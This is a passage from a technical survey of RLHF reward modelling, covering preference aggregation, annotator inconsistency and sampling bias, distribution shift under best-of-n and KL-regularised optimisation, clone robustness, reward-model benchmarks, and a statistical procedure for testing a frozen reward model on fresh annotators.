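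Xiao and colleagues call the result largely incidental because it follows from developers' reluctance to pay for a second label. They recommend counting a pair labeled by several people once, in the majority's direction, as Ge and colleagues did for linear rewards. With free scores and complete rankings, this satisfies PO and PMC for the people who voted. But their majority is only a modestly better guess about the population than a single vote. If 60% of the population prefers one response, the majority of five annotators is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single vote.

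### Following the votes instead of their shares

Several methods are used to draw conclusions about the whole population, including people who never voted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to rank responses by the population's average utility, where utility is how much a person values a response. They assume that each person's votes follow a Bradley-Terry model based on that person's own utilities.

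Standard training can get this ranking wrong. Suppose 70% of people value a response one point above the alternative, and 30% value it ten points below. The first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so it wins 51% of the votes and gets the higher reward. Yet on average, people value it 2.3 points less than the alternative. Aouad and colleagues show that when feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, Bradley-Terry training averages everyone's weight vectors but gives less influence to people whose votes are more predictable, who are the people with the strongest preferences.

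The sign estimator picks the reward that contradicts the fewest votes. It would not help in the example, because the harmful response still has 51% of the votes. Aouad and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming symmetry, which means that deviations from the average utility are equally common in opposite directions. A small group with very strong preferences on one side breaks this assumption.

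If symmetry holds, then in every pair the response with the higher average utility also wins the majority vote. The proof requires the difference between the two responses' deviations to be symmetric. The paper's general assumption is slightly too weak because it gives symmetry only for each response separately, but its version for linear utilities is strong enough.

Under symmetry, the population's majorities form a ranking without cycles, and with unlimited data the sign estimator matches the majority on essentially every pair from the training distribution. Its violation rate is then zero at every threshold above one half, for both voters and non-voters. Like the Kemeny rule, the sign estimator minimizes the number of votes it contradicts. This objective can violate PO for linear rewards, but symmetry rules out the populations where that happens.

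Aouad and colleagues bound the angle between the true average weight vector and its estimate from limited data. For linear utilities and n comparisons, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons. The bound requires some near-identical responses in the data and contains constants that a developer would not know, so a developer can't use it to calculate the required sample size. Finding the reward that contradicts the fewest votes is computationally hard in general, and Aouad and colleagues minimise a smooth approximation in practice.

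Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. The model gave its probability of preferring each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a weight vector to each simulated person and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth.

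| Method, 200,000 comparisons | Angle from the true average | Pairs ranked differently from the true average |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley-Terry** | 63° | About 13% |
| **Sign estimator** | 41° | Just under 8% |

The improvement is large, even though the simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the experiment does not test new annotators or new responses, because the 200 people who supplied the training votes also defined the truth, and the disagreement rate covers all the pairs in the dataset. The simulated people also disagreed only mildly. The probabilities that two of them gave for a random pair differed by ten percentage points on average.

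### Using several rewards

A single reward has to rank one response above the other even when the population splits 60 to 40. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of weighted rewards instead. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and y′, the total weight of the rewards that score y higher equals the share of the population that prefers y. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

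A few reward functions are enough to roughly match a population's preferences. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so with 25 people it would be at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε can always achieve an error of ε, provided that the reward class can express each person's preferences.

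Calibration also limits axiom violations. If a reward with weight α reverses a unanimous preference, the squared error on that pair is at least α². A reward in a set with calibration error ε can therefore reverse unanimous preferences on at most a fraction ε/α² of pairs. This limit is zero with perfect calibration, but with four equally weighted rewards and an error of 0.01 it is 16%, a weak bound.

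Halpern and colleagues also prove a guarantee for unseen pairs and people. Suppose n random annotators judge each of N random pairs. The error measured against their votes equals the error against the population plus noise from having only n votes per pair and a sampling error that shrinks as N grows. The noise averages p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of the population that prefers the first option in a pair, and is the same for every set of rewards.

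The noise does not depend on the rewards, so even one vote per pair is enough to find a well-calibrated set. But with only one vote, a developer cannot directly separate the noise from real miscalibration. With two, the developer can estimate the noise from how often the two people disagree.

For four linear rewards with 768 features, the theorem requires about 900 million pairs to bring the sampling error below 0.1. Even a bound of 0.1 would be too loose to be useful, because answering "50%" for every pair never gives a squared error above 0.25.

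Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight rewards on four datasets and measured calibration on held-out prompts. They compared the results with the lowest error a single reward could achieve by always choosing one side. Sets of two to four rewards had lower error than this on every dataset.

A set of rewards can beat the single-reward limit without being informative. A reward and its exact opposite together give a 50-50 answer on every pair, and this set beats the limit whenever the average majority share is below 75%. The reported averages are below 75% for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so beating the limit is more impressive on the other two datasets.

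| Dataset | Average annotators per pair | Average majority share | Majority share expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiPref** | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| **HelpSteer2** | 3.5 | 74% | 69% to 75% |
| **PersonalLLM** | 10, simulated with model scores | 76% | 62% |
| **Reddit TL;DR** | 7.56 | 84% | 64% to 66% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the average majority share expected from random voting. Small panels often produce lopsided votes by chance, so a 74% majority share among three or four people is not evidence of agreement. MultiPref's share is lower than random voting would give, perhaps because of how the calculation treats ties. Only the last two datasets show clear agreement in these averages, and one of them uses non-human voters.

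The held-out test used new prompts but did not check whether the calibration carries over to a new group of annotators. The theorem covers new people only if the original annotators were drawn at random from the same population.

### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, average utility could have been twice as high.

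Each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. A parameter β controls how reliably people vote for the response they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

Even unlimited votes cannot remove all distortion if each person votes only once. Suppose about 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. On average, A is worth 0.20 and each of the others 0.08. But the large group's preferences are so weak that its members often vote for A, and with the right group sizes every pair splits exactly 50-50, so no method can identify A as the best response from the votes.

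Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that with one vote per person and many possible responses, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

At β = 5, this is 2.53. If training can move the language model any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4. Developers normally limit that distance, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. It can be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that uses no reward model, achieves the best possible distortion in all these cases. It trains the language model so that its responses win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other model within the limit.

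The averages in these theorems cover the whole population, because each voter is an independent draw from it. For a finite number of voters, Gölz and colleagues add an error term that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of voters and grows if some responses rarely appear in comparisons. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and deliberately sets aside how preferences generalise between prompts. It also does not guarantee PO, because a method can have low distortion and still reverse a unanimous preference between two responses that everyone values almost equally.

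### Votes that people would not repeat

All the calculations so far treat a vote as a reliable record of what the annotator wants, apart from random slips. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by looking for cases where the same person rated nearly the same thing twice. It used two datasets with ratings on scales of roughly 0 to 100: PRISM (2024), which contains people's ratings of language model responses, and *PluriHarms* (2026), which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are.

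One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the main results, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 closely matched cases. An appendix gives 55% of 43,933 cases at the same similarity threshold, without explaining the difference. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

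Random inconsistency makes majorities harder to detect but does not reverse them. If 10% of votes are randomly flipped, 60% support looks like 58%, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 235 annotators instead of 150. Errors that mostly go in one direction are worse because they do not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues report this pattern in PluriHarms, where the more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average.

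Their main result is that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and classified each prompt by whether most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, compared with using all annotators, using only the consistent half flipped the label on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The appendix does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while all 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150. If the 18.6% includes all 28 flips, removing the inconsistent annotators flips the label on only about 11% of prompts.

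Panels of five often flip by chance, as the 31.7% figure shows. Splitting the annotators into two random halves would show how many flips to expect from chance alone, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report this comparison. Average ratings differ by over 13 points between the more and less consistent halves. They describe this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

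The measure of inconsistency is debatable too. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones would count as more inconsistent than someone who rates them all the same. Removing high scorers may exclude careless annotators, but also people with more permissive or more finely graded views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

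Repeating identical items is a cleaner check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats, and estimate the added cost at 5% to 10%. This can identify people who answer at random, but not people who consistently interpret "helpful" differently than the developer intended.

### Recruiting the wrong people

A larger panel reflects the population's preferences more accurately only if it is drawn from that population. Suppose a developer recruits from a group that makes up 20% of users. In that group, 60% prefer response a, while only 40% of all other users do. Overall support for a is 44%, so the reward should favour response b. A panel of five recruits, deciding by majority vote, picks response a 68% of the time. With 151 recruits this rises to over 99%, so the extra votes make the developer more confident in the wrong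 answer.

Unanimous panels have the same weakness. If all the annotators come from a group that makes up 60% of users, 59 matching votes show that dissent within that group is at most 5%. The other 40% of users could all disagree, so dissent across all users could be as high as 43%. The same problem affects every population-level guarantee in this section, because each assumes that annotators are drawn at random from the people the reward model is meant to represent.

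A developer who knows the size of each group and has votes from all of them can correct the imbalance by weighting each group's votes to match its share of the population. In the first example, the 20% group would get only a fifth of the total weight. Weighting cannot supply the views of a group with no annotators. It also fails if the people who volunteer differ from the rest of their group, and common demographic categories may not capture the difference. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

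Existing datasets cover narrow populations. *PluriHarms* was designed to capture disagreement, but it has only English prompts and US-based annotators, and it reports that its demographic coverage is limited. Adding more annotators from the same source would make estimates of what Americans think more precise but would provide no information about users elsewhere.

Even a representative panel can vote only on the responses it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that existing ways of collecting preferences cannot learn certain preferences at all, and introduces the Community Alignment dataset as a remedy. Suppose, for example, that both responses to a question about family obligations put personal independence first. People who disagree can only choose the better-written one, so their votes contain no information about the values they wanted the response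 to reflect.

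## When deployed responses differ from the training comparisons

The sampling bounds so far assume that new comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons. Deployment breaks this assumption because users write prompts that were rare or absent in the training data. Developers also optimise a language model (the "policy") for high reward, which steers it towards responses that the reward model overrates.

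### Selecting for high scores

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The base model writes n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. For example, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used n = 64.

Suppose each prompt has a reference answer. Call a response bad if everyone in the population prefers the reference answer but the reward scores the response higher. The reward violates Pareto optimality (PO) on every pair of a bad response and its reference answer. If 1% of base responses are bad and they have the highest scores, best-of-n returns a bad response whenever at least one of the n samples is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

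| Responses sampled | Chance of returning a bad one |
|---|---|
| **1** | 1% |
| **4** | 3.9% |
| **16** | 15% |
| **64** | 47% |
| **256** | 92% |

A developer who checked 100 random base responses would find about one bad response, yet almost half the best-of-64 outputs would be bad.

The increase depends on where the bad responses rank by score. If they fill the second-highest percentile instead of the highest, best-of-64 returns one 25% of the time. The rate is 19% if they are spread evenly through the top 5%, and it stays at 1% if they are spread evenly through all the scores. An even spread through all the scores is unlikely when the reference answer is good, because bad responses outscore it by definition. If the reference outscores 95% of base responses, every bad response is in the top 5%.

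### Multiplying the old rate by the density ratio

A general bound covers any change in the responses. Let w(y) be the density ratio, which is the probability of response y under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Then

new rate = sum over bad responses of (old probability × w(y)) ≤ old rate × largest w.

For best-of-n, w is at most n, because n draws can make any response at most n times as likely to appear. With 1% bad responses and n = 64, the bound is 64%, compared with the true 47%. With 0.1% bad responses, the bound is 6.4%, close to the true 6.2%.

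The bound is loose when the bad responses are not the ones that became much more common, as when they are spread evenly over the scores. It is also loose when a few harmless responses have enormous ratios. A bound based on an average can then be tighter:

new rate ≤ √(C × old rate),

where C is the average of w over responses from the new distribution. For best-of-64, C is about 32, so the bound is 57% when 1% of base responses are bad. For rarer mistakes it is worse than the simple bound, at 18% when 0.1% are bad.

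If both responses in a comparison come from best-of-64, the largest ratio for the pair is 64², or 4,096. Even when only one response changes, the bound grows 64-fold. Suppose a linear reward with 768 features correctly ranks a million independent unanimous pairs, each comparing a base response with a reference answer. If a quarter of all such pairs are unanimous, the earlier bound limits the violation rate among all pairs to 0.5%. When a best-of-64 response replaces the base response, the bound rises to 32%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 45 million unanimous pairs.

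The same formula applies to prompts. If coding questions were 2% of the training prompts and are 40% of the prompts in use, their ratio is 20, and a violation rate of 0.5% could rise to 10%. A developer who has measured the rate separately for each type of prompt can get a more precise estimate by averaging those rates, weighted by the new shares. This works only if the mix of prompts and responses within each type stays the same, and it doesn't cover types that never appeared in training.

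For a trained policy, the largest ratio is usually too big to be useful. If training makes each word in a 100-word response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as likely (1.1^100).

More training data may not help. Suppose everyone's ideal answer is 300 words long and all the base model's answers are shorter. A reward that increases with length then ranks every pair of these answers correctly, however many pairs people label. But a policy trained on this reward will write answers far longer than 300 words, which everyone will like less. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this problem in general. If the reward class cannot express people's true preferences, the best reward for the base model's responses generally differs from the best reward for the policy's responses.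 Standard training finds the first, so it may not lead to the best policy even with unlimited data.

### Low error and high regret

Regret directly measures the damage to the policy as the difference in average true quality between the best available policy and the one training produced. Fluri and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not ensure low regret.

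A small enough average error on the base model's responses guarantees low regret if the base model gives every possible response a probability of at least some fixed p. If the reward model's mean squared error on those responses is ε², no single response can have an error above ε/√p, because that error alone would push the mean above ε². The response with the highest learned reward is therefore at most 2ε/√p worse in true quality than the best response.

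For language models, p is far too small for this bound to be useful. When quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the regret is at most 0.2 if p is 1/100. At p = 1/10,000 the bound rises to 2, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. A response of 100 words, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would then require an error ε of about 4 × 10^−17.

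Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no clever use of the reward model avoids this problem. They compare the chosen response with a better policy and define a coverage coefficient C, the average density ratio of that policy to the base model. For any method of choosing a response and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a case with reward error ε² and coverage at most C in which the regret is at least

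(1/4) × √(C × ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the regret is at least 0.25. A response that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts can have an error of 1, the full range of the quality scale, without raising the mean squared error above 0.0001. The developer cannot tell from the reward model's scores alone which rare responses have large errors.

These results assume one true quality score, so they leave out disagreement between people. If everyone shares that score, every pair the reward model misorders violates PO. Even then, a policy can have low regret while violating PO on many pairs of nearly equal quality, so regret doesn't measure the violation rate.

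### Keeping the policy close to the base model

Developers usually limit how far the policy can move by penalising its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's responses, and it is about 3.2 for best-of-64 sampling.

A limit on the KL divergence also limits the violation rate. The worst policy within the limit raises the probability of every bad response by one factor and lowers the probability of every other response by another. If 1% of base responses are bad, the limits on the violation rate are as follows.

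| KL divergence from the base model | Largest possible share of bad responses |
|---|---|
| **0.01** | 2.7% |
| **0.1** | 8% |
| **1** | 36% |
| **3.2** | 80% |
| **4.6** | 100% |

Improving the reward model has little effect on these limits. Even if only 0.01% of the base model's responses are bad, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the base model can still give bad responses 16% of the time.

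In practice, developers set the strength of the penalty, β, instead of a fixed limit. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting shift as exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If every bad response outscores every good one by the same lead, tilting multiplies the odds of a bad response by exp(lead/β). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.05 in its main training runs. At that strength, a lead of 0.23 would raise the share of bad responses from 1% in the base policy to 50% in the optimal policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with that lead wins only 56% of comparisons. If the base share were 0.01%, a lead of 0.46 would be enough to reach 50%. Actual training may stop well before it reaches this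 optimum.

A stronger penalty gives more protection, but it also makes good responses less likely when the base model rarely writes them, because it penalizes rare responses whether they are excellent or terrible.

Better regularisation can stop extra optimisation from making responses worse. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n eventually deteriorates as n grows, and they propose a method that limits a different divergence, which gives more weight to very large density ratios. On grade-school maths problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while their method's accuracy levelled off. They also prove that the method's regret is the best possible in their framework. But the lower bound above applies to every method, so regularisation cannot remove the regret caused by the reward model's errors.

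*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a simpler adjustment, which is to make the choice among the n responses partly random. A temperature setting controls the tradeoff between reward and divergence from the base model. As the temperature falls to zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

### Near-duplicate responses

The responses in the training data also affect how the reward resolves disagreements. Bradley-Terry training with a free score for each response ranks responses by total votes, and each total depends on which other responses are compared.

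The three news summaries are the same as before. A is short, B is a full page, and C is B with typos. This time, seven people rank them A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A. We then add C′, a copy of C with slightly different typos. People don't care which copy they get, so their votes between C and C′ split 5 to 5.

| Summary | Votes without C′ | Reward without C′ | Votes with C′ | Reward with C′ | Reward with C′, reweighted |
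|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 14 | 1.82 | 21 | 1.61 | 1.82 |
| **B** | 13 | 1.66 | 23 | 1.87 | 1.66 |
| **C** | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **C′** | – | – | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a copy of C, the least popular response, moves B ahead of A, although seven of the ten people still prefer A to B. Each copy gives B three more votes than A, because all ten people prefer B to C but only seven prefer A to C.

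Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the winner. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt this idea to rewards. Their definition requires that when a new response is sufficiently close to an existing one, adding it changes every existing reward by as little as we like, and the two responses get almost equal rewards. It assumes that the vote shares in the data match those in the population, so sampling noise cannot cause a change in rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that regularised Bradley-Terry training fails this requirement.

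Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss on each pair is then multiplied by the weights of its two responses. In the example, if C and C′ each get half of C's original weight, together they count as much as C did alone, and the rewards for A and B return to their original values. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that each person's utility changes only gradually between similar responses.

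In the paper's example, three responses at corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, but their combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.42.

When each response's score can be set independently, reweighting the comparisons preserves Pareto optimality (PO) for the listed responses, because the earlier argument from vote totals works with any positive weights. Clones can therefore change the order only of pairs on which people disagree. Linear rewards lack this protection because duplicates make some comparison directions more frequent.

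Procaccia and colleagues also tested the two methods on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but those focused on art had the highest after extra near-duplicates were added. With weighted training, the averages barely changed. The researchers note that the experiment doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in real datasets.

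Weighting responses by their share of the embedding space is debatable too, because it treats all regions as equally important, which causes the same difficulties as uniform comparison directions. A strange response far from all the others could get a large weight even if nobody would ever write anything like it. A developer could instead weight responses by how often similar ones occur in use, but those frequencies change with the policy.

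Dong and colleagues argue that the embedding is part of the aggregation problem because it determines which responses count as different. But merging near-duplicates does not remove the clone problem. In the example, C and C′ already have equal scores, but each still adds its own comparisons to the loss.

### Measured performance on new prompts and wordings

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 show that good results on one set of comparisons often fail to carry over to another. Malik and colleagues built one from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench, a widely used benchmark.

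New prompts explain only part of this drop. Guessing scored 50% on the original test, which offered two responses, but scores 25% with four. A model that ranks the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would score 73% with three wrong answers, if its mistakes were independent. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult tasks. The best model in their results averaged 84.1% overall but scored 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

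In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether reward models adapt to what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt has two paraphrases.

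A reward model that ignored the differences between these prompts would pick the right response out of four 25% of the time. The best of 24 models did so 49.27% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest accuracy on pairs, 69.97%, and picked the right response out of four 49.16% of the time. It averaged 79.5% on the five parts of RewardBench 2 that also use one correct answer out of four, but the tasks differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of changing prompts alone. Language models wrote the prompts and responses. Zhou and Li manually checked a random 20% of the tasks but did not ask a panel of users which responses they preferred.

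Wu and colleagues apply 28 transformations to RewardBench that change a task's wording or format but should not change which response is correct. The transformations include paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and irrelevant text. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct response puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that it had partly relied on the format instead of the mathematics. The most accurate of seven conventional reward models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

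Wu and colleagues then trained a model with an added penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

| Type of task | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | With penalty: original | With penalty: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| **Difficult chat** | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| **Safety** | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
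| **Reasoning** | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made every drop smaller, even though most of the transformations were not paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original tasks by 2 to 6 points. On safety, it lowered accuracy on the transformed tasks too, so the smaller drop there was not an improvement, because it came from a larger fall in accuracy on the original tasks.

### From accuracy to axiom violations

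These accuracies are not axiom violation rates, because the benchmarks give one correct answer per comparison and don't record how many people agree with it. But accuracy still bounds the violation rate if we assume that the labels match the population's majorities. Let E be the share of pairs that the reward gets wrong, and s the share on which at least a fraction t of the population agrees. The violation rate viol_t is then at most E and at least E − (1 − s), because errors on pairs with less agreement can make up at most 1 − s of all pairs.

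The best model on RMGAP gets about 30% of pairs wrong. If 90% of the pairs had near-unanimous support, the model would violate that support on at least 20% of all pairs. If only half did, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. The maths problems in *reWordBench* are probably closer to the first case, since almost everyone who can check the answers would prefer the correct one.

Paraphrases can reveal violations without any labels. If a reward ranks y above y′ for one wording of a prompt and below it for another, but the majority preference is the same for both, the reward must contradict the majority at least once. On RMGAP, the Skywork model ranked all four responses identically across three wordings in 57.95% of cases. If the paraphrases are truly equivalent and no vote is tied, each of the other 42.05% contains at least one violation among its 18 combinations of response pair and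 wording. The model's violation rate for simple majorities is therefore at least 42.05%/18, or 2.3%. This check cannot detect errors that the reward repeats for every wording.

High accuracy on a benchmark also does not ensure a good policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per question, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. But when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. The policies were much worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's, or when its training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

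### Relabelling and reweighting

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's own responses and retrain the reward on their votes. This finds mistakes quickly. In the opening example, a developer would need to examine about 100 base responses to find one bad one, but only about two best-of-64 outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports this approach with a bound on the policy's error that includes a term for the mismatch between the training responses and the policy's. Collecting comparisons closer to the policy's responses can shrink that term. The paper does not give a rule for how many labels to collect.

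People have to keep labelling, because each time the reward changes, the policy shifts again and exploits different errors in it. If retraining cuts the share of bad responses from 1% to 0.1%, but these still score highest, best-of-64 returns a bad one 6.2% of the time. Checking near-unanimity takes a particularly large number of votes. Ruling out more than 5% dissent requires at least 59 votes per pair, so 3,000 new pairs would need at least 177,000 votes in every round. A trained policy may also write many similar responses, which brings back the clone problem.

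Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by reweighting the old comparisons. Each comparison's loss is multiplied by

w = (new probability of y × new probability of y′) / (old probability of y × old probability of y′).

The method gives more weight to comparisons that the policy would now be likely to produce. With unlimited data, it finds the best available reward for the policy's current responses. It requires the old data to contain some responses like the new ones, and it assumes that people's preferences have not changed.

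With limited data, a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the fit. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, offsetting the increase takes roughly four times as much data. For pairs of best-of-64 responses, the average squared weight is about 1,040. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100,000 old comparisons would be equivalent to about 96 equally weighted ones. Developers can flatten the weights to make the fit more stable, but this moves the target back towards the old responses.

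Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward only after a batch of policy updates, because retraining after every update would take too much computation. They report that their method produced better policies than standard methods on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another way to adapt a reward to the policy's current responses during training and reports faster learning.

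Reweighting also cannot add a preference that the reward cannot express. In the length example, a linear reward refitted to answers above 300 words would favour shorter ones, and one refitted to answers below 300 words would favour longer ones again. A reward with a term for squared length could learn the 300-word ideal if some of the labelled comparisons include answers on both sides of it.

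## Testing a trained reward model on fresh prompts and annotators

A developer can measure how often a reward model's rankings contradict people's by testing it with prompts and annotators that played no part in training, however the model was trained or repaired. Unlike the VC bounds, this test has to cover only one finished model, so a network with 7 billion weights needs no more test prompts than a linear reward with 50 features.

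The old comparisons can't serve as the test, because training chose the reward to fit them.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the reward model.
2. Draw N prompts at random from those that users send, and have the deployed policy write two responses to each.
3. For each prompt, recruit a new panel of k people at random from the population that the model should represent. Show them the two responses in random order and have each person pick one.
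4. Count the prompts on which a chosen event occurs. For example, all k people prefer the same response, but the reward does not score it higher.
5. Convert the count into an upper bound on the event's true rate.

The developer should fix N, k and the event before collecting any votes. They should also keep test prompts that resemble training prompts, because if users send such prompts, removing them makes the sample unrepresentative of actual use.

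Step 5 uses an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the event has true rate u, the binomial formula gives the probability of seeing j or fewer events in N independent trials. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which this probability falls to 5%. With no events, the equation is (1 − u)^N = 0.05, so u is about 3/N. For example, 300 trials with no events give an upper bound of about 1%.

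| Prompts | No events | One event | Five events |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| **1,000** | 0.30% | 0.47% | 1.0% |
| **3,000** | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |
| **10,000** | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.11% |

Rare, high-stakes topics need their own samples. A developer who wants a 1% bound on each of ten such topics, with 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, needs 528 clean prompts per topic instead of the 300 needed for a single topic.

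### Inferring population support from a few votes

The violation rate viol_t depends on the population support p(q), which nobody observes. We can still bound it from small panels. Let U_k be the probability that all k people on a fresh panel prefer the same response and the reward does not score it higher. Then

viol_t ≤ U_k / t^k.

None of the papers discussed so far states this bound, but it can be derived as follows. Suppose at least a share t of the population prefers y in a pair, but the reward does not rank y higher. Each annotator prefers y with probability at least t, so all k of them do with probability at least t^k, and the test then counts an event. Such pairs therefore contribute at least t^k × viol_t to U_k.

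If a developer tests 1,000 prompts with panels of five and never finds all five annotators preferring the response that the reward model scores lower, then the rate of such cases, U_5, is at most 0.30% with 95% confidence. A response with at least 90% support wins all five votes with probability at least 0.9^5, or 0.59, so the reward model reverses preferences this strong on at most about 0.5% of all pairs. If 2% of votes are misclicks, a response with 90% support gets each vote with probability 88.4%, and the bound rises to 0.55%.

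Increasing the panel size k makes t^k smaller, which weakens the bound, but with smaller panels even a perfect reward produces events, because a panel can agree by chance on the response that most people reject. Suppose 30% of pairs have 98% support and the rest have 70% support. The table shows results for a reward that matches the majority on every pair, tested on 1,000 prompts.

| Event counted when the reward contradicts | Votes needed | Typical number of events | Bound on viol_0.9 |
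|---|---|---|---|
| **A single annotator** | 1,000 | 216 | 27% |
| **All of 3 annotators** | 3,000 | 19 | 3.8% |
| **All of 5 annotators** | 5,000 | 2 | 1.1% |
| **All of 7 annotators** | 7,000 | 0 | 0.6% |
| **All of 10 annotators** | 10,000 | 0 | 0.9% |
| **At least 9 of 10 annotators** | 10,000 | 0 | 0.4% |

The last row uses a more general version of the bound that does not require complete agreement. The developer counts an event when at least m of k annotators prefer the response that the reward fails to favour, where m is more than half of k. They then divide by the probability that a response with support t would get at least m of k votes. For t = 0.9, this probability is 74% for nine out of ten votes and 35% for ten out of ten, so allowing one dissenter roughly halves the bound when there are no events.

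To restate the result as a share of near-unanimous pairs, we divide by the share s of all pairs that have at least 90% support. This requires a lower bound on s. A pair with less than 90% support produces a unanimous panel of k with probability at most c = 0.9^k + 0.1^k. If a share A of all panels is unanimous, then

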